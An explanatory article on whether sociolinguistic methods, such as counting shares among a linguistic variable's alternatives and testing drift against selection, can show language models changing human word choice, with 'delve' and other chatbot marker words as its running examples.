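# Can sociolinguistic methods detect language models reshaping the human text they learn from?

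## How model-favoured words can get into human text

A language model is a computer system that learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and can then write or edit text itself. Most people meet one through a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. By 2026, around half of American adults used chatbots, and 24% used them daily (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center). Models learned their English from people, who now read, paste and perhaps imitate what models write. Linguists have therefore begun to ask whether models are also changing human English, and whether existing methods for studying language change could detect it.

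The usual example is the verb "delve". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports word counts from 26.7 million abstracts in PubMed, a public database of mostly biomedical research. Between 2020 and the first months of 2024, the form "delve" rose from 0.58 to 8.50 occurrences per million words, and "delves" rose from 0.21 to 14.38. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.5 million full papers, in which the verb is nearly absent before 2023, peaks in 2024 and drops sharply in 2025.

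"Delve" is a marker word, meaning one that models use much more often than people did in comparable text. A writer who avoids "delve into" needs another way to say the same thing, so linguists would study the phrase together with alternatives such as "examine" and "explore". They call such a set of alternatives a linguistic variable.

### The training loop

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text, much of it from the web. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) documents one public collection of such text, made from English web pages that the Common Crawl foundation gathered between 2013 and 2024. Because the collection includes pages gathered after ChatGPT's release, it can include chatbot output that people had pasted onto the web.

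*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes how a family of Japanese models was trained, information that many developers keep private. Pretraining took about 10.5 trillion tokens, some of them from selected FineWeb pages. To select these pages, the team had an existing model grade 450,000 web documents for educational value, trained a small classifier on the grades, and ran the classifier over 24.5 billion documents. The existing model's grades therefore helped determine which web text the new models learned from. After a shorter stage aimed at question answering and longer documents, the team tuned the models on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers.

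That last step usually depends on preference data, meaning records of which of several answers people liked better. Preference data is also the most likely reason models overuse "delve", though the evidence is mixed. Juzek and Ward looked for the marker words in Wikipedia, news text and other likely training sources, and found them far rarer there than in ChatGPT's output. They then gave scientific abstracts to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and measured how uncertain each version's word-by-word predictions were. The version without tuning scored almost the same on human abstracts (1.616) as on ChatGPT's (1.633). The version tuned on dialogues and human ratings scored 1.051 on human abstracts and 0.886 on ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT's style was more predictable for it. That fits the idea that tuning produces the style, but the measure covers every word in an abstract, not just the marker words.

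Juzek and Ward tested directly whether people prefer text with marker words. They asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without these words, and found no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the opening sentence, people preferred the version without it, possibly because they already associated it with chatbots. Juzek and Ward still think it plausible that hurried, badly paid raters take certain words as a sign of quality, which would teach a model to use them.

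Once a company releases the tuned model, the model's word choices reach many people at once. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) notes that ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months, and that one model, GPT-3.5, dominated the market for roughly 18 months. People ordinarily pick up words from many different speakers and writers, but chatbot users who have never met all draw on the same set of probabilities.

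Some of what people read ends up in their own emails, papers and web pages. About one in ten English web pages in a July 2026 sample showed signs of AI authorship. Developers collect web pages to train the next models, so, as *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) puts it, today's language becomes tomorrow's training data. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) raises the possibility that each cycle amplifies the shift towards model-favoured words.

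Pasted model output could fill the training data with "delve" without changing anyone's own vocabulary, and people could start saying "delve" even if no developer ever trained on new text again. In *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic*, a theoretical article on models and language change, Han (2026) accordingly treats the return of such words to training data as a possible later development that the argument about speakers doesn't need.

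### Four explanations for one rise

The abstract of a 2024 paper might contain the sentence "This study delves into the causes of poor sleep among night-shift nurses." The word "delves" could have got there in at least four ways.

A model-favoured word can get into a paper when the author asks a chatbot to polish a draft and it replaces a word such as "examines". The sentence is then model-written text, a term that covers anything a model generated or edited, whoever published it. The author's own habits may not have changed. Juzek and Ward's list of marker words gives good reason to think this happens a lot. They picked out 50 words whose use in PubMed had risen for no obvious reason, had ChatGPT write 9,953 abstracts for papers from 2020, and compared these with the human originals. ChatGPT overused 21 of the 50. An overlap that large is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show whether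 a model or a person chose the word in any particular abstract.

Perhaps the author typed "delves" unaided, after months of seeing it in chatbot answers or in papers that colleagues had run through a chatbot. This would be uptake, a person's use of a model-favoured form in language produced without a model's help. Uptake can occur even in people who have never used a chatbot. Anderson and colleagues treat whether these words come from tool use or uptake as the main open question about them, and Han argues that written data alone cannot answer it. Researchers are therefore interested in unscripted speech, where speakers cannot paste in a model's text. Both Anderson and colleagues and Yakura and colleagues report some increase in model-favoured words there.

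Third, the author may have picked the word up from other scientists in 2019, as it was slowly coming into fashion. Almost all of Juzek and Ward's 21 words were already rising in use before ChatGPT. *Delving Into PubMed Records* (Matsui, 2025) tracked 135 terms that earlier studies had linked to chatbots, along with 84 ordinary medical phrases, from 2000 to 2024. Use of the ordinary phrases stayed roughly level, while use of the chatbot terms began to climb in 2020 and climbed faster in 2023 and 2024. Matsui suggests that models learned from text in which these words were already becoming more common, that tuning on human ratings amplified the models' use of them, and that chatbots then sped up the rise.

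There are two reasons to be careful with that early climb. Matsui chose some terms because other researchers had noticed them increasing, and a list chosen that way will tend to include words that were already rising. The translation service DeepL and the writing checker Grammarly also spread between 2020 and 2022, so software may have influenced some text written before ChatGPT, although Matsui thinks their effect was small. A gentle earlier rise can hardly account for a fifteenfold jump in four years, but it does mean that some of the 2024 uses of "delve" would have been there anyway.

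Finally, this author may not have changed at all. Suppose that nursing researchers have always liked "delves", and the database has recently added more of their papers. The count would rise because the topics or the writers in the sample had changed. A change in topics is easier to check than a change in writers. "Omicron" was among the words that rose most between 2020 and 2024, because of the Covid variant. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2024) shows that the unusually frequent words of the Covid years were almost all content words, such as "remdesivir", while those of 2024 were almost all style words, which suit a paper on any subject. This makes topic a less likely explanation for "delve", but it could still explain other marker words. Anderson and colleagues found "align" rising in technology podcasts, at a time when people in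 that field constantly talk about aligning AI with human values.

A change in the mix of writers is harder to rule out, because it can also change how often style words appear. In *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) show that "Figure" with a capital overtook "figure" during the 1960s in Google's collection of digitised English books. They attribute this to a growing share of scientific texts, which are full of captions and references to numbered figures. This could have happened without any writer changing their habits. Chatbots could even cause a similar shift by helping people who would not otherwise publish in English to do so.

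In all four cases, PubMed holds the same twelve words under the same date, and the yearly count of "delves" goes up by one. The real rise probably has several of these causes, and a frequency curve can't show how much each one contributes.

### Two traditions that study change

Variationist sociolinguistics grew out of the American linguist William Labov's work in the 1960s. It starts from the premise that speakers of the same language choose among alternatives in patterned ways. In one early study, Labov asked staff in three New York department stores for something on the fourth floor and noted who pronounced the "r" in "fourth floor". Staff in the more expensive stores pronounced it more often. Researchers in this tradition count how often speakers use each alternative when they could have used it, then compare groups, settings and periods. To study "delve" this way, they would measure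 its share of all the cases where writers chose "delve", "examine" or "explore", and compare that share across writers and over time, which is much more informative than a raw count per million words.

Language-contact research studies what passes between languages or dialects when their speakers meet, from single borrowed words to whole patterns of grammar. An influential account by the linguist Salikoko Mufwene describes a community's language as a pool of competing forms, from which each speaker builds a personal version using the forms they happen to encounter. Han extends this account to chatbots. In Han's view, a model draws on the language of a whole population and changes the proportions of competing forms in what individuals then read, rather than acting as one more speaker. People's chances of encountering a given form therefore differ from what they would be through human contact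 alone, though people still choose which forms to adopt or reject. The comparison with ordinary contact is loose, because a model belongs to no community and its developer can change which forms it produces overnight with an update.

### Has human usage changed, and did models cause it?

These are separate questions, and the four explanations answer them differently.

| What happened | Has human usage changed? | Did models cause it? |
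|---|---|---|
| A model wrote or edited the text | Not necessarily | They raised the count, which is a different thing |
| People took the word up from models | Yes | Yes |
| The word was rising anyway | Yes | No, except for any extra speed they added |
| The topics or writers changed | No, only the sample has | Not directly |

Both answers matter to people who train or test models on human text, because they use it as ground truth, the data treated as correct. If the whole rise consists of model-written text, they can find and remove that text, or collect writing from people working without a chatbot, however hard that may be. Uptake would defeat these remedies, because people would use words such as "delves" even when writing unaided, and a perfect filter for model-written text would let their sentences through.

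Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training. That is a large claim to base on a few dozen words, and a verb that occurs a few times per million words will not by itself change a training set much. The worry is more serious if less noticeable habits also spread from models to people. Raters used to chatbot prose might then reward it, and a developer would mistake the effect of earlier chatbots for independent approval. Similarly, a test that compares a model's writing with recent human writing could show the gap closing because people had started to write more like models.

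What a developer should do about these changes depends partly on their cause. If scientists were already using "delve" more often of their own accord, a model's increased use of the word partly reflects a change in human usage, and Anderson and colleagues see little reason for concern about that kind of change. If people picked up the word from models, their text partly reflects an earlier model's tuning, and training on it as a record of human preference would reinforce the effects of that tuning. Telling these cases apart requires a counterfactual estimate of what usage would have been if chatbots had not been released. Nobody can observe that directly, because there is no comparable English-speaking world without ChatGPT.

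## Choosing what to count

To estimate how often people would have used "delve" without chatbots, researchers first have to decide what to divide its count by. Most figures so far use the total number of words. A sociolinguist would usually use the number of places where a writer could have used "delve", whether or not they did.

Labov (1972), in *The Isolation of Contextual Styles*, defines a linguistic variable by stating every context in which it occurs, listing the variants that a listener can reasonably tell apart, and setting up a numerical index to measure them. He then applies what he calls the principle of accountability, which is to "report values for every case where the variable element occurs" in those contexts. For the New York "r", he recorded both dropped and pronounced cases in words such as "beer" and "board". He left out a final "r" before a vowel, as in "four o'clock",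 because New Yorkers pronounced it much more often there and including those cases would have blurred the pattern.

Vocabulary is harder to treat this way. Tagliamonte (2025), in *The Linguistic Variable*, offers "pail" and "bucket" as a simple case, but "delve into" and "examine" are less interchangeable. A doctor can examine a patient but not delve into one, so an accountable count would exclude sentences like that and keep those in which a writer announces a subject of inquiry. Even there, "delve" suggests a deeper investigation. Tagliamonte accepts that no two forms mean the same thing everywhere, and asks only that they have a similar function in the contexts under study. Applying that standard takes a good deal of judgement, and two linguists could easily disagree about which sentences to count.

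### Shares and rates

Suppose a journal prints a million words a year. In 2019, its authors introduce a subject with "delve into", "examine" or "explore" 100 times, 5 of them with "delve into". The table compares that year with two invented versions of 2024. In the first, the journal prints more review articles, which announce their subjects more often. In the second, the mix of articles is the same, but the authors choose differently among the three verbs.

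| | Uses of any of the three verbs | Uses of "delve into" | Rate per million words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 5% |
| 2024, more reviews | 300 | 15 | 15 | 5% |
| 2024, new habits | 100 | 15 | 15 | 15% |

The rate triples in both versions, but the share rises only in the one where authors change their habits. A change of content can also affect the share, though. If review authors had always been fonder of "delve into" than other authors, printing more reviews would raise the share, and the researcher would have to compare reviews with reviews.

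The choice of denominator also matters. The linguist Benedikt Szmrecsanyi imagines a language whose only surviving texts are of one type, in which a religious rule at first forbids any mention of the future. When the rule lapses, the future marker becomes much more frequent, in a curve that looks just like language change. Dividing by the count of another grammatical marker, such as the present tense, doesn't help, because people still mention the future more often than before. The future marker has to be compared with other ways of expressing the future.

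A rate is still the right measure of exposure. The corpus linguist Sean Wallis points out that corpora are very good for estimating how likely a reader is to come across a form. Readers come across "delve" more often whatever the reason for its rise. To argue that people picked up a word from models, a researcher needs both the rate, to measure exposure, and the share, to measure choice.

Most research on chatbot vocabulary reports only rates, partly because the alternatives can be impossible to list. A writer who begins a sentence with "Additionally" could have written "Also" or "And". The writer could also have used no connecting word, so nearly every sentence in the corpus would count as a place where "additionally" might have appeared.

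### Discounting a change of topic

When the alternatives can't be listed, a researcher can still try to remove the effect of topic from the rate. Karjus, Blythe and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language*, start from the idea that a rising topic carries its vocabulary up with it. For each word, they find the 75 words most strongly associated with it, judging by how much more often these turn up nearby than their overall frequency would predict. They then work out how far each of the 75 has risen or fallen since the previous period:

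change = ln(frequency now) − ln(frequency before)

They estimate how the topic has moved by averaging these changes, with more weight on the closer associates. Subtracting this estimate from the word's own change leaves the part that topic doesn't explain.

In their worked example, "payment" rose from 71.2 uses per million words of American English in the 1910s to 151.5 in the 1920s, a change of 0.75 on this scale. Its associated words rose by 0.45 over the same decade. Subtracting that leaves 0.30, a rise of about 35%, whereas the word's raw frequency more than doubled.

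Across two centuries of American texts, topic accounted for roughly 25% to 30% of the variation in how noun frequencies changed from decade to decade. Karjus and colleagues also checked that the method doesn't remove real competition between words. They gradually replaced a few stable nouns, including "roof" and "town", with invented synonyms and found that the replacement was still detectable after the adjustment.

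The method fits marker words less well. Karjus and colleagues tested it on common nouns with at least 100 uses in each period, whereas "delve" is a fairly rare verb. Because "delve" suits almost any subject, there may also be little topic effect to subtract. The method could also subtract too much: if chatbots tend to put "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" in the same passages, the words will become one another's associates, and the adjustment will treat their joint rise as a topic coming into fashion. The test with invented synonyms doesn't rule this out because it replaced only isolated words.

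Miletić and Falk (2026) control for topic differently in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* They had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from 2022 computational linguistics papers, using prompts that their colleagues and students had used for polishing. Since each pair of passages has the same content, any difference in wording comes from the model. They then compared about 20,000 papers from 2020 to 2022 with about 17,500 from mid-2023 to 2024. Technical terms such as "prompt" became more common in the real papers but rarely stood out in the polished passages. Nearly all the words that stood out in both the real papers and the polished passages were general ones.

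Several of the changes in the real papers look like one word replacing another, as with "use" and "utilize" or "then" and "subsequently". But these are separate rates for each word, and nobody has checked each sentence to see whether the other word would have fitted. "Utilize" also seems to be changing its meaning. Miletić and Falk found it shifting from "use to the fullest" towards plain "make use of", which would allow it to replace "use" in more sentences. A careful count of the pair would have to allow for this change in meaning.

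### How researchers make lists of marker words

The quickest way to list candidate words is to collect ones that people have already noticed. Another is to search a corpus for words whose frequency jumped after 2022, as the biomedical study of excess vocabulary did. Both are reasonable ways to find candidates, but, as with Matsui's list, the words are chosen because they rose, so their rise can't then serve as a test. Juzek and Ward's comparison with ChatGPT's own abstracts only partly solves this, because it started from words that had already risen.

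In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek built the lists without looking at how usage changed after ChatGPT. For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 and cut each one near the middle. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, then completed each sentence from its first half, so every beginning had one ending by a journalist and one by the model.

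Juzek then looked at the first 12 words of each ending, ignoring punctuation, and counted how many endings contained a given word, treating forms such as "emphasizes" and "emphasized" as one word. The measure is the log prevalence ratio. With equal numbers of human and model endings, it comes to

ln[(model count + 0.5) / (human count + 0.5)]

"Emphasize" appeared in 5,180 model endings and 16 human ones, so its score is ln(5180.5/16.5) = 5.75, which means the model used it about 314 times as often. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the ratio finite when the human count is zero. "Additionally", which appeared in 421 model endings and no human ones, scores 6.74, the highest on the English list. Juzek ignored words that appeared in fewer than 20 model endings to keep out flukes. Yakura and colleagues' "GPT score" for spoken words is based on a similar comparison of human and model text.

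The shared beginnings do much to control for topic, but the English top ten still includes "conservationist", which is hardly a matter of style. Four of the ten are verbs in "-ize": "emphasize", "revolutionize", "revitalize" and "personalize". If the software counted the British spelling "emphasise" as a separate word, part of that enormous ratio could arise because a model that uses American spelling was continuing sentences from British newspapers.

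### Testing the lists on news

For the test, Juzek took the top 20 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each language and compared their combined frequency in news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. It rose in 26 of the 34 languages, and the average change across all 34 was an increase of 15.1%. The frequency of 20 baseline words, which the model and the journalists had used equally often, fell by 4.5%. The frequency of the top words rose by 25.5% in English, 70.8% in German and 88.9% in Romanian, but fell by 33.2% in Persian and 29.9% in Japanese.

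The average rise is fairly robust to the number of words counted and the choice of baseline. With 50 words per language instead of 20, the rise is 9.9%, against a fall of 3.5% in the baseline. With a baseline matched for part of speech, the rise is still 15.1%, against a fall of 2.5%. The significance tests add less than they seem to, because a test on billions of words can be expected to find even small changes significant. All 34 languages show a statistically significant change, including the eight that went down.

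This part of the study, however, uses a rate, the count of the 20 words divided by the count of all words in the news, so the control for topic used to make the lists doesn't carry over to the test. The news collection consists of shuffled sentences with no record of which outlet each came from, and its mix of sources varies from year to year. Juzek acknowledges this and suggests that it may explain some of the falls, but it could equally explain some of the rises.

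Using 2020 and 2021 as the starting point is also a problem because news in those years was full of the pandemic. A model trained on many years of text would overuse words that the pandemic had crowded out. Those words would get on to the list and then recover by 2023 even if chatbots had no influence. The best evidence against this comes from ten languages with data back to 2012, in which Juzek followed selected words for emphasising, for importance and for care or rigour. On average, these words stayed fairly level until 2021 and climbed after 2022, which doesn't look like a recovery from the pandemic. But they are chosen examples, and the same check on all 20 words in each language would be more convincing.

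GPT-4.1-mini also came out after the period under test, so it may have learned to overuse some words from news in which they had already become more common. This is less of a concern because Juzek repeated the English exercise with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model that people were using during the period, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean the same order.

The lists also resemble one another across languages. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" are among the top 200 words in 24 languages, nouns meaning "importance" or "priority" in 20, and adjectives meaning "innovative" in 18. Juzek found these by translating and reading the lists, after an automatic measure of similarity in meaning proved unreliable for individual words. That measure rated the Dutch for "finish" closer to "emphasize" than "beklemtonen", which means "emphasise". The recurrence is hard to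 explain by accidents in one country's news, but it is a pattern in the model's word choices and doesn't show that human languages are growing more alike.

### One model's habits

All 34 lists come from one model. When Juzek compared English rankings across companies, the ranking from GPT-4.1-mini had a correlation of 0.85 with the one from Anthropic's Claude Haiku but only 0.46 with the one from Google's Gemini. Repeated runs of GPT-4.1-mini on different sentences agreed at about 0.96, so chance doesn't account for the gap. A GPT list is therefore a rather poor guide to what a Gemini user has been reading.

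In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) argue that a model's output resembles an idiolect, one person's habits of expression. They suggest that much of what researchers have written about "AI language" really describes ChatGPT. They cite a survey of 44 studies, only 15 of which looked at more than one family of models.

Their own evidence comes from six models in a 2024 dataset and six in a new one from 2026, all writing on the same topics from the same prompts. In texts about health misinformation, Claude Haiku 4.5 used 30,612 contractions (such as "don't") per million words, while GPT-5.4 Mini, from the same 2026 group, used 1,236. In an analysis of the 150 most frequent words, some models' texts formed tight, separate clusters, while others spread more widely or overlapped. Two new runs of an old Mistral model overlapped almost completely.

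Rudnicka and Juzek describe the idea of a shared AI language as compatible with the idea that each model has its own idiolect. In the word-frequency analysis, the strongest pattern separated the 2024 models from the 2026 ones, whichever company had made them. The one exception in the newer group, Mistral Nemo, dates from mid-2024. Models of the same generation clearly have something in common. The comparison with a person also has limits, because a person's idiolect stays fairly stable from one situation to the next. The contraction counts and the word-frequency analysis both used a single topic and fixed prompts, so they can't show whether a model keeps its habits across very different requests.

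Anyone tracking human usage therefore has to treat a list of marker words as specific to a model and a date. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) tested 17 published marker words on 14,262 papers from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, covering 1982 to 2026. Eleven of the words had more than doubled in frequency by 2024 from their 2021–2022 level, but only six were still at double that level in 2026. "Delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024 and back to 0.06 in 2026, while "underscore" kept rising. "Tapestry" had its only real spike in 1995, when CHI authors were discussing software called Tapestry.

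Differences between models could also be useful. Rudnicka found in earlier work that, in texts about diabetes, ChatGPT tended to use "glucose" and Gemini tended to use "sugar". If people do pick up words from chatbots, the word choices of the two models' regular users should drift in different directions, which we would not expect from a general change in English.

### Grammar, punctuation and the dash

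Words are easy to count, but writers can easily notice and avoid them. Grammar is less conspicuous. Miletić and Falk measured about 1,000 features of their passages and kept 24 that helped to tell earlier papers from later ones. Negations and clauses such as "when users chat with the system" were more common both in the later papers and in the passages that GPT-3.5 had polished. But very common words such as "the" and "of" made up more of the later papers and less of the polished passages, so something besides this kind of polishing must have been changing the papers.

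Kosch and colleagues used the same class of small grammatical words to rule out topic as an explanation. A classifier using the frequencies of 157 of these words could tell CHI papers of 2021–2023 from those of 2024–2026 with a score of 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same method scored only 0.58 when they split the years around 2014. One of the clearest signs was a fall in "of", which they link to a shift from phrases like "adaptation of the user interface" to "user interface adaptation". Miletić and Falk, however, found fewer compounds in passages that GPT-3.5 had polished. Newer models may behave differently, or CHI authors may have had their own reasons for the change.

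That pair of phrases would make a good linguistic variable, since a researcher can find and count both versions. *Expanding the scope of grammatical variation* takes this approach with 3,425 examples, recording ten properties of each, such as the length of the modifying phrase, to see what affects the choice. This takes far more work than searching for "delve", which is presumably why studies of chatbots rarely do it.

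Rudnicka and Juzek found that negative contractions such as "don't" were about nine times as frequent in the 2026 models as in the 2024 ones, even with Claude Haiku 4.5 excluded. But the newer models also used "not", "is", "are" and "do" more often, which suggests that they had more opportunities to contract. Those extra opportunities may explain some of the ninefold rise, and measuring how much would require counting "do not" as well as "don't".

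Rhetorical habits are even harder to count, because there is no obvious list of places where a writer might have hedged a claim. Kosch and colleagues counted words such as "may" and "suggest" and found almost no change at CHI between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026. Words that strengthen a claim, such as "clearly", rose from 42.5 to 49.4 per 10,000. These figures are rough, because counting from a word list doesn't separate an author's own hedges from those in quotations.

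The em dash, the long dash that many readers now take as a sign of a chatbot, is also hard to count, even though it is a single character. In the CHI papers, its recorded rate is zero from 1982 to 1990, positive for several years in the 1990s, and zero again in 1996, 1998 and 2000. These swings reflect how each volume was scanned, not how often authors used dashes, and in some years the same mark came out as two hyphens. In 2001, double hyphens fell from 0.47 to 0.06 per 1,000 words, while the shorter en dash jumped from 0.005 to 0.83. Rudnicka and Juzek had a similar problem with contractions, because their models' texts contained eight different characters that could serve as an apostrophe. A search for only the usual one would have missed many contractions.

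Kosch and colleagues avoided the problem by counting every character that authors or scanners used for a dash between words. The total stayed between 0.68 and 1.41 per 1,000 words in every year through 2025, then rose from 1.21 in 2025 to 2.08 in 2026. Swapping one kind of dash for another can't change this total, so the rise is probably real, although it rests on a single year's papers and Kosch and colleagues treat that year as provisional.

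Even the repaired count only measures how often dashes appear. Writers can set off an aside with dashes, brackets or commas, and Miletić and Falk found more brackets in the human passages and more commas in the polished ones. Counting all three at CHI would distinguish a growing preference for dashes from an increase in asides.

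## Testing change against ordinary drift

A phrase can gain share from its alternatives for years by chance. Even if a researcher counts carefully and finds that "delve into" has gained share from "examine" and "explore" four years in a row, the rise may have no specific cause.

*Neutral evolution* (Blythe 2011) describes a simple model of drift. A speaker remembers which form was used on each of a fixed number of occasions when somebody expressed a certain meaning. To express that meaning again, the speaker picks one of these memories at random and repeats the form. The new use then replaces another random memory. The speaker has no preference, but a form that happens to come up a few times in a row fills more of the memory, so it is more likely to come up again. Under fairly broad conditions, letting speakers store one another's uses changes only the speed of the process.

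Drift is change through chance copying, with no force favouring any form. Its usual mathematical version is the Wright–Fisher model from genetics. In each generation, N new uses replace the previous N, and each new use copies an old one at random. If a form's share is x, its expected share in the next generation is also x, with a standard deviation of √(x(1 − x)/N).

With a share of 5% and an N of 100, the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points, so "delve into" could easily reach 7% a generation later. Its expected share then stays at 7%, because nothing pulls it back to 5%. A few more increases by chance would look like a trend. With an N of 10,000, the standard deviation is only 0.2 points, so chance would take far longer to move the share as much.

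*Reliable Detection and Quantification of Selective Forces in Language Change* (Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues, 2023) explains that N measures how much a form's share fluctuates, not the number of speakers. That fluctuation depends partly on the size of the community, but also on how often people need the variable and how long they remember what they heard. A generation in the model is just a unit of time.

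### Selection and the S-shaped curve

Selection means that some force consistently favours one form over its alternatives. Guerrero Montero and colleagues use a version in which selection of strength s multiplies the odds of the favoured form by eˢ in each generation. If s is 0.5 and there is no chance variation, a form that starts at 5% reaches 13% after two generations, 28% after four, 51% after six, 74% after eight and 89% after ten. Plotted over time, these figures form an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then gradually levels off.

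Many completed changes follow this curve. *Symmetry and Universality in Language Change* (2015) gives the example of "couch" replacing an older word for the same piece of furniture, and treats the curve as a sign that something favours the new form. *Frequency patterns of semantic change* (2017) cites a survey by Blythe and the linguist William Croft that gathered about forty such cases, but it also cites a study in which some changes followed an exponential curve.

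Drift can produce an S-curve too. In *Detecting evolutionary forces in language change*, Newberry, Ahern and colleagues (2017) simulated a form under pure drift, and its share wandered up and down. When they averaged the same series into five periods, as corpus linguists average texts into decades, they got a smooth S-curve. Since averaging can make five points of pure chance look like a completed change, three or four rising yearly figures for a marker word are weak evidence of anything beyond drift.

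Chatbots complicate the distinction between drift and selection. A speaker who copies phrases at random from memory has no preference for "delve into". But if 5% of that speaker's memories now come from a chatbot that uses the phrase 60% of the time, and the other memories contain it 5% of the time, its overall share rises to almost 8%. The share will keep rising as more chatbot uses come in. A statistical test would count this steady push as selection, so a positive result doesn't mean that people prefer the phrase.

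Models can also contribute to drift. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, studied what happens when a very simple text generator learns from a collection, replaces part of it with its own output and learns from the result. If the generator draws single words at random and nobody filters its output, the process is a form of drift. If the output also replaces the whole collection each time, the process is exactly the Wright–Fisher model. A word's expected frequency doesn't change, but a word that makes up a fraction p of the text has a (1 − p)ᴹ chance of being absent from the next M words. At the rate of "delve" in PubMed in 2020, 0.58 per million, a new batch of a million words would have a 56% chance of containing none. Selection occurs when people or ranking systems decide which output to publish. Real language models are far more complicated than this generator,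 but the result shows why evidence of drift doesn't rule out AI involvement.

### The Frequency Increment Test

To test whether drift could explain a change, Newberry and colleagues borrowed the Frequency Increment Test from genetics. It starts by rescaling each change in a form's share:

Y = (vᵢ − vᵢ₋₁) / √(2vᵢ₋₁(1 − vᵢ₋₁)(tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁))

Here vᵢ is the share at time tᵢ. Chance moves a share further when the two forms are about equally common and when more time passes between measurements. The denominator adjusts for both effects. Under drift, the rescaled steps should scatter around zero, so the researcher uses an ordinary t-test to check whether their mean is zero. The researcher doesn't need to know N, because it affects how widely the steps scatter but not their average.

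Suppose "delve into" has shares of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.24 in five successive years. The first step is 0.02/√(2 × 0.10 × 0.90), or about 0.047, and the others are about 0.065, 0.079 and 0.090. Their mean is large relative to their spread, giving a t of about 7.6 and, with only four steps, a p-value of about 0.005. Steps this consistent would be rare under drift, so the researcher can reject it. But the test doesn't identify the cause. ChatGPT, a new style guide or a fashion among journal editors could each have produced these shares.

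The calculation also treats each share as exact. If the researcher had found only 100 relevant sentences a year, sampling error would be three or four percentage points, about as large as the yearly changes.

### English verbs and the choice of time periods

Newberry and colleagues applied the test to 36 English verbs with both a regular and an irregular past tense, such as "sneaked" and "snuck". They tracked the regular form's share of each verb's past-tense uses in a corpus of more than 400 million words of American English from 1810 to 2009. They could reject drift for only six verbs. Four of these were moving towards the irregular form ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove") and two towards the regular one ("weaved" and "smelled"). They estimated a false-discovery rate of 30%, so about two of the six are probably false positives.

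"Detecting evolutionary forces in language change" suggests that speakers were following rhymes when "dove" gained on "dived" and "quit" gained on "quitted". "Dove" rose as the spread of cars made "drove" more common, and "quit" rose as "hit" and "split" became more common. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on evidence about other verbs that the paper's statistical test for drift doesn't use.

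Drift was enough to explain the changes in the other 30 verbs, but that doesn't rule out selection. Newberry and colleagues think some force probably did favour "knit" over "knitted" but was too weak to distinguish from chance. They also found that, among the verbs most consistent with drift, rarer ones fluctuated more. Marker words are mostly rare, so they should fluctuate more by chance than common words do.

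The results depend on how researchers divide the data into time periods. In *Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora*, Karjus, Kirby and colleagues (2018) repeated the analysis with 13 divisions. Most again produced significant results for between three and seven verbs, but not always the same ones. "Sneak" was significant in almost every division that gave each period a similar number of uses, but in none that gave each period the same number of years.

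"Burn" shows how this happens. Newberry and colleagues used a first period so long that "burned" already had 86% of uses in it, and they concluded that drift could explain the rest of the rise. When the same corpus is divided by decade, "burned" rises from 36% to 62% to 82%, which Karjus and colleagues consider typical of strong selection. The broad finding that drift can explain most of these verbs still holds in their reanalysis, but the result for any one verb is much less secure. A researcher who tries several divisions and reports one could get almost any answer for some verbs.

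### A more flexible method

The t-test assumes that the rescaled steps follow a normal distribution, which they approximate poorly when a form is very rare or nearly universal. Karsdorp, Manjavacas and colleagues (2020) avoided this assumption in *Classifying evolutionary forces in language change using neural networks* by training a neural network on simulated examples of drift and selection. Their classifier was less sensitive to the choice of periods. However, it does not estimate the strength of selection, and every training example had an N of 1,000.

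Guerrero Montero and colleagues work directly with the Wright–Fisher model. They find the values of N and s that make the observed shares most probable, then find the best N with s fixed at zero. To judge whether selection improves the fit by more than chance would, they simulate 1,000 series under drift and run the same comparison on each. Their approximation of the model assigns a probability to a form dying out or taking over completely, so it still works when shares are close to 0% or 100%.

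On the same 36 verbs, with periods of 10, 20 and 40 years, 27.8% of the older test's results were unreliable because the steps weren't normally distributed. The new method avoids that problem, and it supports selection for ten verbs, including "burn" and "spill", which Newberry and colleagues had attributed to drift. The choice of period length still affects many p-values. Guerrero Montero and colleagues attribute this to the data, because some changes are hard to classify. That may be right, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know about one particular word.

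### The years since 2022

Annual figures from 2022 to 2026 give only four year-to-year changes, whereas Newberry and colleagues had between 6 and 13 periods per verb. Monthly figures would give more periods but fewer uses of the variable in each, and Karjus and colleagues recommend at least about 100 per period.

The change was also abrupt. Suppose the share of "delve into" had been 5%, 5%, 6%, 12% and 25% in five successive years. This fivefold rise is much larger than the one in the earlier example, but the rescaled steps are 0, 0.03, 0.18 and 0.28. They vary so much that t is only 1.9 and p is about 0.16, so the test fails to reject drift. The test detects steady pressure well but often misses sudden jumps. Karjus and colleagues found the same in simulations, where the test missed more than 90% of changes over only ten periods once selection was strong enough.

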